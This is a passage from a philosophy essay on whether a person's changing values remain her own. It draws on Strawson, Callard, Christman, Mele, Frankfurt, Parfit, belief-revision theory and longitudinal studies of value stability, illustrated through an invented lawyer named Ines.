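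In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman sees a difficulty for theories of this kind. He describes a toddler who piles pillows on the sofa and says he is building a fort to keep safe from the animals. If the boy is only trying, at each moment, to fit the description "fort-builder", the story is unnecessary, because a list of descriptions would do just as well. Hinchman also asks who a person could be telling the story to, since people don't normally tell themselves things they already know.

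His own answer is that when someone forms an intention, her acting self is a character in a story that she addresses to a still later self. A dieter expects her part in the story to feel absurd when the desserts arrive. But she also expects her sense of where the story is going to keep her in the part, as an actor may play a scene he dislikes for the sake of the play. This is a useful account of how intentions hold together, but each story concerns only one intention. A person could tell herself many such stories, each ending with the meal or the trial it was about, without ever combining them into the story of her life.

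The examples from MacIntyre and Velleman support a similar conclusion. To understand the man's digging, we need to know about the garden but not about his schooldays. The walker on Fifth Avenue needs to remember his errand to set off again, but he doesn't need to know what his life is about.

### Strawson's episodic people

In his 2004 essay *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson rejects the claims that people naturally experience their lives as stories and that they ought to, because a good life requires it. He thinks both claims have become orthodox. He distinguishes "diachronic" people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future, from "episodic" people, who don't. Strawson counts himself as episodic. He knows that he is the same human being who was once a child, and he remembers things from his past, but he has no sense that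 they happened to the self he now feels himself to be. He reports that he and others like him live perfectly well, and suggests that Montaigne, Stendhal and Virginia Woolf were also episodic.

He also thought that telling one's story could do harm. People smooth and embellish their memories when they retell them, so someone keen to tell her story may end up knowing herself less well. This is a danger for self-governance. If Ines tells everyone at 32 that she was always meant to be a defender, she may lose sight of what changed her mind and what might change it again. The cult could also have given her a convincing story, in which she was lost until she met its leader.

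One reply is that Strawson's life has a narrative structure whether or not he feels it, because he has spent years on books and arguments that his readers could tell a coherent story about. Strawson anticipated a version of this reply. He said that if making coffee counts as a narrative because it involves doing things in the right order, then the claim that life is narrative is trivial. His opponents therefore have to explain what a story adds to an ordinary plan. If it adds a theme that runs through a whole life, or a sense of oneself as the hero of that life, then many capable people seem to do without it.

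Schechtman gave a more careful reply in 2007, separating two things her earlier theory had treated as one. To be a person among others, someone has to recognise that their past actions affect what they owe now and that their present actions will affect them later. To have the same self over time, they also have to identify with their past and future from the inside. An episodic person may recognise these connections without identifying with their past or future. For example, they may pay a mortgage they took out twenty years ago even if they feel that somebody else signed the papers.

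This reply concedes most of Strawson's position, and an account of self-governance should concede that much and no more. If Ines at 32 finds her 22-year-old self as remote as a cousin, she can still repay her student loan, keep her promise to her brother and use what she learned as a prosecutor. If she refused to repay the loan because a different self had borrowed the money, she would have a serious problem, but the problem wouldn't be that she failed to see her life as a story.

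Strawson is describing only himself, and he may be wrong about how he works. But some evidence from psychology fits his account. In 2015 Daniela Palombo and her colleagues described three healthy adults who had never been able to relive events from their own past, yet knew the facts of their lives and managed everyday life normally. The impairment was much more severe in the patient known as K.C., who after a motorcycle accident couldn't remember any particular event in his life or imagine one in his future. Yet in 2012 Donna Kwan and her colleagues reported that when he chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later, he weighed the future much as other people do. His case shows that taking the future into account doesn't require being able to picture oneself in it. It doesn't show that someone can run a life without such memories, because he depended heavily on his family.

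Other studies look at the stories people tell about themselves. In 2012 the psychologist Jonathan Adler published a study of 47 adults who wrote about themselves before and during psychotherapy. Their stories became more coherent, and they increasingly described themselves as in control of their lives. Only the second change went along with better mental health, and it tended to come before the improvement. If coherence were what mattered in a life story, we would have expected the first change to go along with better mental health instead. But describing oneself as in control isn't the same as being in control, and a study of patients in therapy may not tell us much about everyone else.

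In 2023 Benjamin Rogers and his colleagues found that people whose life stories resembled a hero's journey, with a quest, allies and a transformation, reported more meaning in their lives. Prompting people to retell their lives this way also increased their sense of meaning. Such stories may therefore be good for people, but the participants made no new decisions about how to live during the exercise, so it didn't improve their record of governing themselves.

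## When a change of values is the person's own doing

Ines's move from prosecution to defence wouldn't become her own doing just because she told it as a quest. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) presents a dilemma that seems to show nobody can give herself new values. Callard adapts it from an argument against moral responsibility by Galen Strawson, the critic of life stories.

Suppose Ines has come to care about the dignity of people accused of crimes. If this value follows from values she already had, she has only worked out what she was committed to all along. For example, she may always have wanted to protect people from harm and has now realised that defendants need protection too. If the new value doesn't follow from her old ones, nothing in her explains why she adopted it, so the change must have come from luck or outside influence and was not her own doing.

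Working out one's commitments can take years and change a person a great deal, so it may seem harsh to say she hasn't created anything. Callard grants this, but asks where Ines got her wish to protect people. That wish, too, either followed from an earlier value or didn't. If we keep going back, we reach a small child who was in no position to create anything.

Callard thinks that familiar accounts of self-change don't escape the dilemma. A feminist may conclude that, given her other values, she ought to care about a certain form of activism. But she still doesn't care about it, so she has a new judgment and not a new value. She could try to make herself care, as someone who values health might join a gym hoping to start enjoying exercise, but then her existing values would already determine what she was trying to become. The philosopher Jean Hampton praised a banker who had wanted to be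 a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. Callard points out that he needed courage but had little to learn, because he already knew what he wanted.

### Learning to love classical music

According to Callard, the dilemma combines two reasonable requirements with a questionable assumption. The old and new selves must be connected, or the change isn't the person's own. The new self must also have some value that doesn't depend on the old ones, or nothing has really changed. These requirements conflict only if the old values have to be the standard for the new ones. Callard thinks it can be the other way round, and calls this kind of change aspiration. It works like this for someone who learns to love classical music:

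1. She gets an inkling of the value. One concert moves her, although she couldn't say what was good about it.
2. She acts on a reason she grasps only in part. When she enrols in a music class, part of her reason is something she can already appreciate, such as her teacher's approval. The rest is the value of the music, which only the person she is becoming will fully appreciate. Callard calls such reasons proleptic.
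3. She treats her present responses as inadequate. She pinches herself to stay awake, and arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't back out and see a film.
4. She measures her progress against the listener she is trying to become. She can't yet do this reliably, so she leans on her teacher, though less and less as she improves.
5. Eventually she can listen without pinching herself, and she recognises this as what she was after all along.

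Her love of music is new, because she couldn't have derived it from what she valued before. It is also not accidental, because she worked for it, and her efforts make sense as attempts to acquire it.

The music student understands her own reasons less well than someone with an unfinished plan does. A man who wants an entertaining evening but hasn't decided what to do still knows that he should finish his work first. The student doesn't fully know why she is taking the class, so she doesn't fully know why she is buying a bus pass to get there.

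Callard argues that the student's change has ordinary causes, such as her inkling and her wish to understand it, so her future self does not have to influence her backward in time. The later self matters only as the standard for judging whether her efforts succeed.

A better objection is that the music was valuable before the student came along, so its value could guide her without any help from her future self. Callard answers that pinching oneself is normally a sign of not appreciating music, and that the student's pinching counts as a response to the music's value only because it is a step towards listening properly. That seems right, but the student's teacher already listens properly, so the standard needn't come from the student's future. Many learners also give up. If the student quits after a year, the music lover she was trying to become will never exist, but it still made sense for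 her to go to class. So it is safer to say that her efforts depend on the value she is trying to acquire. Callard thinks it matters little whether we speak of the value or the self, as long as we explain the clumsy early efforts by what they are meant to develop into.

Korsgaard's view of agency suggests another worry. If a rational action has to express the person's own mental activity, it is hard to see how something she doesn't yet grasp could guide her. Callard answers that a partial grasp can be enough, since the student is acting to gain knowledge she doesn't yet fully have. Dividing the process into separate actions, each with an ordinary reason, such as a chocolate bar she has promised herself for sitting through an opera, would make her love of music a by-product of what she did rather than something she achieved.

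The most serious problem for an account of self-governance is that a cult recruit may also fit the description. She has an inkling of something important, treats her doubts as signs of how far she has to go, and relies on people who are further along. If her recruitment succeeds, her later self will wholeheartedly approve. Callard's point that the learner relies less and less on others helps a little, since many cults try to keep their members dependent. But a recruit could become a confident preacher who needs no supervision. To distinguish her from the music student, we need to know more about what the teachers did and what each learner could still question.

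### What changed, and what caused it

Aspiration covers only changes that someone is trying to make. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, describes three broader kinds of value change. Anna replaces a value when she changes her mind about the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. Bob adds one when he comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. Clara, who used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, refines that value when she comes to think it also rules out deceiving people without lying. Ines may have done all three by ceasing to want offenders to suffer, beginning to care about defendants as well as victims, and deciding that the justice she always valued includes a fair hearing.

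Ammann holds that a change of values is real only if it shows in how a person reasons and acts, and only if it could have gone differently. She imagines a child who hates violence. He might become a pacifist, or he might conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Either value would grow out of his hatred of violence without following necessarily from it.

This weakens the dilemma of self-creation, because new values can be related to earlier ones without following from them. Callard would ask what determined the values the child came to hold, and would call the outcome arbitrary if nothing did. But reasons can support a choice without ruling out every alternative. If he became a pacifist after years of reading and argument, it would be odd to attribute that to luck.

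Ammann argues that we can always invent a deeper value to explain away a change of values, and that the explanation tells us very little. A sceptic who thinks only superficial values change might say that when Garry comes to love poetry, he has merely found a new source of the pleasure he always wanted. But knowing that Garry wants pleasure doesn't help us predict whether he will take to jazz.

The same change can also have different causes. Ines might have learned how often innocent people plead guilty, or sat with a frightened nineteen-year-old before his sentencing. She might have noticed that her views on punishment conflicted with her views on addiction. A senior defender could have persuaded her. Or she could have drifted, spending her evenings with defence lawyers and picking up their outlook without noticing.

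A change of values caused by illness is usually the hardest to credit to the person. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, notes that dementia may cause people to lose their grip on things that used to matter to them, and asks whether caregivers should follow their former values or their present outlook. But illness can also make people think. If a heart attack led Ines to reconsider how little she saw her brother, any change in her values would come partly from the illness and partly from her own thinking.

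Knowing the type of cause therefore doesn't settle whether a change is the person's own, since "other people" includes both music teachers and cult leaders. Ammann is interested in this partly because of artificial intelligence. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values change, and that aligning these systems must include ensuring that the systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

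### Three tests

The philosopher John Christman proposes judging a value by how the person who holds it would react to its history. His original test, which Alfred Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, was whether she resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted it had she paid attention. As Baumann (2008) explains in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, Christman now asks whether she would feel deeply alienated from the value if she reflected on it in light of how she came to have it. Alienation here means feeling constrained by the value and wanting to repudiate it.

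Baumann gives the example of Hanna and Peter, who are both fiercely competitive. Peter feels alienated from this trait when he considers how he acquired it, but Hanna doesn't. On Christman's account, the trait is therefore Hanna's own but not Peter's, even if they had the same upbringing. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, considers this attention to history a crucial advance in a theory that began from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's.

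The two versions of the test have opposite weaknesses. People often resist changes they later welcome, so the original version could count against Ines if she fought her growing sympathy for defendants. The later version relies on the reactions of someone the change has already shaped. Christman tries to address this by requiring that nothing has undermined her ability to reflect, and that she would react in much the same way in a range of circumstances.

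Alienation is also an uncertain guide. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister argues that theories based on endorsement or non-alienation all have difficulty with certain agents, and that we need to distinguish two forms of endorsement. The problem would arise, for example, with a man so self-critical that he would feel uneasy about any value once he examined where it came from. His unease would come more from his self-criticism than from the values themselves.

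Mele looks instead at what happened to the person. He argues from cases of psychological twins, two people whose minds are now exactly alike. One developed her values in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. If only the first twin's values are her own, as most people think, the difference must be in their histories.

Weimer (2009) sets out Mele's test in *Beyond History*. A value fails the test if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her principles, and if as a result she is practically unable to get rid of it. However, the bypassing doesn't matter if she arranged it herself. It also doesn't matter if she has or had other values that would support her embracing the new one, unless those other values are themselves unwanted products of bypassing that she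 can't get rid of.

Parents teach children many values before they can assess them, so a ban on bypassing might seem to rule out much of early education. Mitchell-Yellin's review of *Taking the Measure of Autonomy* reports that Killmister rejects historical conditions for this reason. Mitchell-Yellin suggests that we could build history into the idea of valuing itself. If valuing something involves responding to how it fares over time, nobody can acquire a value instantly through hypnosis, but a child's early training can grow into real valuing. This excludes values implanted overnight, but not values that a cult instills over months.

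Weimer argues that a good history isn't enough for self-governance, because a person can lose control of a value that began as her own. Mele's example is Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin for research. When she realises the experiment is too dangerous, she can't get rid of the desire. Weimer adds Beth, who has the willpower to quit and a rehabilitation programme to help her, but whose addiction prevents her from thinking clearly about whether she should.

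Weimer concludes that a person must be able to recognise when new information calls a value into question, and to change the value if she judges that she should. This condition, responsiveness to reasons, doesn't require her to be able to drop the value whenever she likes. Weimer discusses Martin Luther, who reportedly defended his religious reforms by saying, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther's inability to give up his cause doesn't make it any less his own. But suppose someone had shown him, the night before he spoke, reliable evidence that the biblical passages he relied on were forgeries. If he had been unable to take this seriously, we might begin to doubt that he was in control of his convictions.

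### Where the tests disagree

Four cases show how the tests can give different results. The first is the conversion of Paul, who according to the New Testament persecuted Christians until he saw a light and heard a voice on the road to Damascus. The second is the version of Ines whom a cult captured and made devoted to its leader. The third is Rosa, an invented woman who grew up where girls leave school at 12. She once wanted to be a doctor, but the wish faded, and at 30 she sincerely thinks study is a waste of a woman's time. The fourth is the ordinary Ines, who came to value defence work after meeting defendants and learning about prison.

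| Change | Christman: would the person reject the value after seeing how it arose? | Mele: did the change bypass the person's control and leave a value that can't be shed? | Responsiveness: could the person reconsider in light of new information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's conversion | Probably not, since he believes God caused it. His own. | Perhaps, but his earlier devotion to God supports the new faith. Probably his own. | Unclear. It depends on whether any evidence could move him. |
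| Ines's indoctrination | Perhaps not, if the cult has made her grateful. Possibly her own. | Yes. Not her own. | Probably not. Not her own. |
| Rosa's adaptation | Unclear. She might resent it or be content. | Partly, but she might shed the value if a school opened. Possibly her own. | Perhaps, if she had a real chance to study. Possibly her own. |
| Ines's move to defence | No. Her own. | No. Her own. | Yes. Her own. |

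The tests are meant to show whether a value is someone's own, which is not quite the same as whether she brought about the change. Paul's faith can be entirely his own even if he did nothing to bring it about, just as people usually fall in love without trying to. Callard's music student can take credit for the change as well as the result. Ines is somewhere in between. She didn't set out to care about defendants, but she kept visiting them when it would have been easier not to, and she thought about what she saw.

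Indoctrination is the hardest case for Christman's later test. Weimer suspects that any test based on how a person would react will struggle with psychological twins, because her reaction is determined by her present mind, which is what the brainwashers changed. Christman can point to his requirement about reflection. Baumann reports that Christman suggests checking whether the person could realistically imagine choosing otherwise if she came to value the alternative. If Ines can't imagine leaving the cult under any circumstances, she fails. But then the result depends mostly on the condition of her reflective abilities and very little on her lack of alienation.

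Mele's test handles this case better, but on its own it can miss deception. A cult might leave a recruit's judgment intact and feed her forged documents about the outside world. She would then reason her way to devotion, so the cult wouldn't have bypassed her capacities. If she is responsive enough that she would leave on learning the truth, she still has some control over her values, although she has lost control over the information she bases them on.

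The tests also treat recovery differently. Suppose Ines leaves the cult, regains her ability to question what it taught her, and still likes living communally. This value began with indoctrination, but she could now give it up, so it no longer fails Mele's test. That seems right, because otherwise a value acquired through indoctrination could never count as the person's own, even if she later questioned it and chose to keep it.

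### Adapting to hardship

Philosophers would call Rosa's low opinion of study an adaptive preference, even though nobody brainwashed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes adaptive preferences as those that people unconsciously fit to oppressive social conditions. The philosopher Jon Elster compared the process to Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

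Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that this undermines autonomy, but thinks Elster doesn't adequately explain why. Colburn argues that it does so because the influence is covert. Rosa believes she has no interest in study because it is pointless, when she actually lost interest because she couldn't study. By contrast, a violinist who injures her hand might try to learn to love conducting. She is also adapting to what is possible, but she knows she is doing so and why.

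The distinction matters because adapting is often sensible. *Adaptive Preferences* contrasts two kinds of theory about women who accept abuse. On the first, these women are irrational or lack autonomy. On the second, acceptance can be a sound response to the alternatives they have. The two kinds of theory may partly describe different women. A woman who stays with a violent husband because leaving would be more dangerous can be reasoning well without having changed her values. If she has come to believe that she deserves the violence, there is much more reason to doubt that this change was her own.

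Christman lists social conditions that can prevent people from appraising themselves properly, including denying them all education, punishing them for curiosity about alternatives and training them for only one role. On his account, Rosa's contentment may count for little if her upbringing left her unable to assess it. But if she could reflect well and still felt no alienation, he would have to accept that her preference was her own.

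The philosopher Marina Oshana thinks this approach gives too much weight to what is in a person's head. Baumann describes two of her examples, a slave who is content with his situation and a woman who always defers to other people's wishes. Both might pass Christman's test, but Oshana thinks neither is autonomous, because they lack the social standing to run their own lives. Christman objects that requiring this standing turns autonomy into an ideal that excludes people who have chosen other ways of life.

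Whether a person's values are his own is a separate question from whether he has the power to govern himself by them. The slave's love of gardening may be as much his own as anybody's, and he may even have come to value obedience by his own reasoning. But his owner can overrule him about where he lives and what he does tomorrow, so he has very little power to govern himself by those values. The same is true of Rosa if her husband can forbid her to study, and in her case the lack of power also helped to form the value.

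### Changing what one can't help caring about

Frankfurt's later work makes it especially hard to credit a person with changes in her deepest values. He argued that people care about some things so much that they can't bring themselves to act against them. He called this volitional necessity, and Luther was one of his examples. An addict may also be unable to do otherwise, but he can hate his craving. Someone under a volitional necessity doesn't want to overcome it, so Frankfurt regarded it as part of her will rather than an obstacle to it.

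Suppose that one of these deepest cares changes. While the person still had it, she couldn't have willed to betray it, and she didn't want to be able to. So either something other than her will removed it, or it had already lost its hold on her before she gave it up. In both cases, the change doesn't seem to be her own doing. Frankfurt's claim that Agamemnon's choice destroyed him suggests an even bleaker view, that the change may destroy the person it would be credited to.

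In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm argues that Frankfurt overlooks the freedom to change what one cares about. Helm's example is Martin, an executive devoted to his career. He misses his son's school play and his daughter's football matches without feeling any great loss. But he can see, if only intellectually, that he and his children are missing something. He resolves to spend more time with them and to come to care about what interests them. At first he has to force himself, and his feelings will change only later, if at all.

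Helm reads Frankfurt as counting a desire as part of a person's will only if she cares about satisfying it. That makes it hard to explain how Martin can use his will to do things he doesn't yet care about. Helm thinks caring is mainly a pattern of emotions and desires. Someone who cares about a goal fears for it when it is in danger, feels hopeful when it is within reach, and gets angry with people who obstruct it. Martin can't create this pattern by deciding to, but he can decide to sit in the stands every Saturday, where the pattern might develop.

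A defender of Frankfurt can answer that Martin already cares about being a good father, since he remembers how much his own father mattered to him. This deeper care guides the change in his more superficial ones, which is consistent with Frankfurt's theory. The answer is plausible for Martin, but it puts him on one side of Callard's dilemma, because his new interest in his children comes from something he valued all along. It doesn't work for someone whose deepest care changes.

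Another defence is that Frankfurt wasn't mainly concerned with where cares come from. *The passivity of self-satisfaction* argues that critics often miss his aim, which was to draw attention to how people avoid being passive in caring about what they care about. On this reading, a person can take an active part in a care that she never chose and can't give up. But the paper also concludes that Frankfurt says too little about people who are unable or unwilling to interpret themselves, and so can't adequately identify their passivity. A contented cult member might seem to take as active a part in his cares as Luther did in his.

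Luther's words suggest a better answer. According to Weimer, he reportedly said that he would retract nothing unless scripture or clear reason convinced him. He couldn't abandon his cause at will, but he could say what would change his mind. A person under that kind of necessity can still change her values in a way that is her own doing, because the change could come from her own judgment.

Weimer goes further and asks for something many good people couldn't do. In an example from Mele, CIA agents convince a devoted father that they will ruin his children's lives unless he stops caring about them, and that the children will flourish if he does. Weimer thinks that if the father sees he has a decisive reason to get rid of his love but can't, he no longer possesses it autonomously. It seems more accurate to say that he is in a terrible position. He understands the threat and can try to satisfy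 the agents by moving away and never calling. He can't stop loving his children just by deciding to, but Martin can't become interested in football that way either. If Martin does come to love the matches, he can take credit for going while they still bored him, though probably not for the moment they first absorbed him.

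## How a set of values can stay stable while its parts are revised

Suppose Ines changes some of her values every year, and each change is her own by any test we like. By 60 she may have hardly any of the values she had at 22. She never broke with her past in any one year, so it is hard to say when she could have stopped governing herself, even though it is also hard to say what she has kept.

In *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, Parfit (1973) distinguished two ways the parts of a life can be related. Connectedness is a direct relation, such as that between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the later action. Continuity is a chain of such relations. A woman who remembers nothing of a certain day in her twenties is not connected to it by memory, but she still has continuity of memory with it if, on each day since, she could remember the day before. Parfit was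 writing about personal identity, but the distinction also applies to values. Ines at 60 is connected to her younger self by any value she still holds, and is continuous with that self if each year's values overlapped with the next year's.

### Losing a tenth every year

To see how far the two can come apart, imagine that Ines has 100 values and that each year ten of them, picked at random, give way to new ones. An original value has a 0.9 chance of surviving each year, so after *t* years the share of originals left is 0.9^t:

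| Years since 22 | Original values left | Overlap with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% |
| 38 | 2% | 90% |

Continuity stays the same throughout, while connectedness with her 22-year-old self almost disappears.

Self-governance can't require connectedness across a whole life, since a value Ines dropped at 30 no longer has to support anything she does at 60. But continuity alone isn't enough, because if a lottery picks which values she drops, nobody governs the change, however much her values overlap from one year to the next. Ines must make the changes herself, or at least be able to question them.

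She also needs some connectedness in the medium term. Suppose an appeal takes three years and depends on three of her values. Each has about a 73% chance of lasting that long, so the chance that all three last is only about 39%. She might find new reasons to finish the appeal, but she couldn't count on that. So her values, like her plans, need to stay connected for as long as her undertakings last, which may be a few months for a trial and twenty years for raising a child.

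### How fast people's values change

Psychologists have followed the same people's values for up to 26 years, and their findings can help us judge whether a tenth a year is realistic. Most of these psychologists use the theory of Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten broad values, including security, achievement, benevolence (caring for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). He arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

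Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) surveyed high-school students four times for *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) compared Australian adults' answers two years apart in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed people from the German peace movement in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, and Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) used a Dutch panel in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*. They matched the panel's questions, which came from an older survey by Milton Rokeach, to Schwartz's values.

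The correlations below measure how consistently people keep their positions relative to one another on a given value over time. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps the same relative position, and 0 means the earlier answers don't help predict the later ones.

| People | Interval | Correlation | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 465 students, aged 15 to 18 | 3 years | Medium to high | Dominance and concern for nature rose; benevolence, excitement and pleasure fell |
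| 2,875 Australian adults | 2 years | .42 to .75, averaging .55 | Not reported |
| 242 German peace activists, about 28 at the start | 18 years | .48 to .69 between surveys about 3.5 years apart | Conservation (order, politeness and tradition) rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8 |
| 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 | 12 years | .38 to .48, averaging .44 | Mostly among the youngest, for whom security rose and excitement fell |

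The Dutch figures suggest that lasting change is much slower than a tenth a year. If a tenth of people's values were replaced at random each year and nothing else affected their answers, the correlation would be .90 after one year and .28 after twelve. The actual correlations were .53 and .44. People's answers differed a lot after one year but only a little more after twelve, so most of the difference must be short-lived, and may reflect people's moods or the roughness of the questions. On a crude calculation, a lasting turnover of about 2% a year would fit these figures better.

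This also affects how we should read *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024), which covers 10,860 people from the same panel over 11 years. About half of all the variation in values was within individuals, but differences in how fast individuals' values were steadily rising or falling explained only about 1% to 2% of the variation. The steady average changes were small too. The largest was in universalism, which rose by about a fiftieth of a standard deviation a year.

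The surveys can also miss changes that matter to the person. Ines's move from prosecution to defence might not change her scores, because she would rate equality and helpfulness highly both before and after. And the surveys record what people say they value, so Rafael, the reluctant football fan, would presumably give football a low score even though he follows every match.

### Why a stable population can contain changed people

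A high correlation between people's ratings at two times doesn't show that anyone's values stayed the same. Suppose three lawyers rate the importance of security at 2, 4 and 6, and ten years later at 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is a perfect 1, although all three now care more about security. Conversely, if nearly everyone gives kindness about the same score, tiny changes can alter how people rank relative to one another and produce a low correlation.

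These correlations also measure how people compare on one value at a time, whereas a person's standpoint depends on how she ranks her values against one another. She could stay above average on both achievement and benevolence for twenty years and still change which one she puts first when they conflict.

Leijen and colleagues therefore also compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The correlation averaged .61 but ranged from −.97, an almost complete reversal, to 1.00, no change. For a quarter of the sample it was below .47. Some people whose rankings reversed may have misread the questions or answered carelessly, but the spread is too wide to infer much about any particular person from the average.

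Comparing people of different ages is even less informative about how an individual's values change. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) charts age differences among 80,814 people, but a 60-year-old may differ from a 20-year-old because she grew up in another era, not because she changed.

The way a person's values relate to one another does seem to stay fixed even when their priorities change. In four long-term studies, *The structure of intraindividual value change* found that when one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. But this pattern is much the same for everyone, so it can't be what makes Ines's changing values her own.

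### Four things that might stay fixed

Martin (2025), in *Selfhood and autonomy from a dynamical perspective*, argues that development must have some boundaries, because otherwise we couldn't distinguish it from random change. The lottery shows why this is plausible. There are at least four candidates for what supplies the boundary, and they would restrict Ines in different ways:

| What stays fixed | What Ines may change | What she may not do |
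|---|---|---|
| A core of deep values | Her tastes, her methods and her lesser values | Sacrifice a deep value to save a lesser one |
| A higher-level plan or identity | Her employer, her side in court and her reasons for practising law | Drop the law on a whim halfway through her career |
| A method of revision | Any value, if enough of the others support the change | Replace everything at once |
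| Openness to reasons | Any value, plan or method | Shut out evidence that she is mistaken |

### A core of deep values

The idea of a core with a changeable edge has a precise counterpart in the theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s. Suppose Ines believes that a witness is honest, that he had a clear view, and that an honest witness with a clear view would have picked out the right man. It follows that her client was at the scene. Then she sees a video that puts her client in another city. Logic tells her that she has to give up at least one of her three beliefs, but not which one. In the theory, she makes room for the new belief before adding it:

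K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

K is her set of beliefs and p is the new one. The operation ÷ removes enough from K that it no longer implies that p is false, and + then adds p and whatever follows from it. She ranks her beliefs by entrenchment, roughly how reluctant she is to give them up, and removes the least entrenched first. She might decide that the witness didn't have a clear view after all, but still think he is honest.

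Values could work similarly. At 22, Ines wanted to protect people and also wanted offenders to suffer. When she came to think that harsh sentences left more people in danger, she stopped wanting offenders to suffer but still wanted to protect people, because that value was more deeply entrenched.

A core of unchanging values preserves much more of the original set over time. Suppose that 20 of Ines's 100 values never change and she replaces ten of the other 80 each year. Her values still overlap by 90% from one year to the next. But 41% of her original values remain after 10 years and 26% after 20, compared with 35% and 12% without a core, and the share never falls below 20%.

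People seem to have something like a core set of values. Lake and colleagues found that for most of the 20 values they measured, the more important a value was to someone, the more stable it tended to be. For wealth, the two-year correlation was .92 towards the top of the range of importance and .25 towards the bottom. They suggest that people act more often on the values they care about most, and that acting on a value strengthens it. Personality traits showed no such pattern. Benevolence was an exception among the values, perhaps because social pressure makes people act kindly whether or not kindness is especially important to them.

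But values differ from beliefs in ways that limit the model. Ines has to give up one of her beliefs about the witness because they can't all be true. If loyalty to her brother conflicts with her duty to a client, she has to disappoint one of them, but she can still value both loyalty and duty. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in 1965 that a desire that someone doesn't act on in such a conflict can persist, for instance as regret, while a belief can't persist once the person discovers it is false. Values also mostly change by degrees. Ines may come to care a little less about winning, whereas in the basic theory a belief is either in the set or out of it.

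Entrenchment is also a poor guide to which values deserve to stay. It makes sense for a person to protect her most entrenched beliefs if they are the ones that most help her understand the world. But a value may be entrenched because she has examined it for years, or because she is afraid to examine it. After the cult has indoctrinated Ines, her devotion to its leader is her most entrenched value, so if she followed the model, she would give up all her other values first.

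The core can change too. In the theory of belief revision, only logical truths are immune to revision, so even a deeply entrenched belief can go if keeping it would mean losing even more. But the original theory describes only one revision at a time. Each revision yields a new set of beliefs without a new ranking of how entrenched they are, so the theory doesn't determine what should happen at the next one. Later theorists, including Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl in 1997, proposed rules for a series of revisions. Over a whole life the ranking may matter most, since one value can move from the edge to the centre over ten years while another moves out. If Ines's core values are slowly replaced in this way, she loses the lifelong connectedness they were meant to secure. She doesn't obviously lose any self-governance, provided she could question each change and her deep values last long enough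 for her to finish what they led her to begin.

### Plans and identities that outlast their parts

A higher-level plan can last while a person changes the plans below it, as when Bratman's law student switches subjects but still means to earn her degree. An identity, such as being a lawyer or a sister, can likewise last while the values below it change. Ines may practise law at 25 for the excitement, at 40 for her clients and at 60 for the junior colleagues she trains, and being a lawyer would connect these values.

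It is difficult to decide how general the identity should be. If it is specific, such as being a prosecutor, then Ines was right to give it up. If it is as general as being a decent person, it could survive almost any change, but it would rule out very little.

A person can also change the standard for deciding whether their identity has survived. *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (Barrette, 2008) explores this problem in Robert Nozick's work. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick suggested that people partly decide what counts as still being themselves by giving some features more weight than others. Usually they keep the weights they have used before, much as a court follows precedent. But sometimes a person makes a decision that sets new weights, and those weights then justify the decision.

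Barrette gives the example of a Jewish man during the Holocaust who could get his family's passports validated by convincing the Nazis that he was one of them. He can't lie convincingly, so he can succeed only by really becoming a Nazi. Once he has, he no longer cares about his family or religion, and by his new standard he has lost nothing essential. If the new standard always decided whether something essential had been lost, no change could ever count as a break.

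Barrette therefore argues that a radical change preserves the person only to the extent that it is valuable, and contrasts the convert to Nazism with Malcolm X, whose life as a petty criminal became part of his reason for fighting the conditions that had produced it. The contrast is useful, but the value of the result seems the wrong thing to focus on when asking about self-governance, since people can govern themselves into a worse life. Unlike the convert, Malcolm X could explain his change by drawing on both his old outlook and his new one. The convert's original reason was to save his family, and he can no longer see why that mattered.

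### A method of revision

Perhaps no value in the set has to stay fixed, as long as the person revises the set in the right way. The best-known method is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her general principles with her judgments about particular cases. When they conflict, she changes whichever she finds less convincing, continuing until they fit. For example, Ines might believe that people should always get the punishment they deserve, but be unable to accept that a frightened nineteen-year-old should spend ten years in prison for carrying a package. She could amend the principle or decide that her sympathy has misled her.

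The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, without a dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they need the others to keep them afloat while they do it. A person can revise their values in the same way. They might eventually replace all of them, but at each stage they rely on most of their existing values while they revise the rest. This keeps their values continuous from one stage to the next, with a reason for each change, unlike in the lottery.

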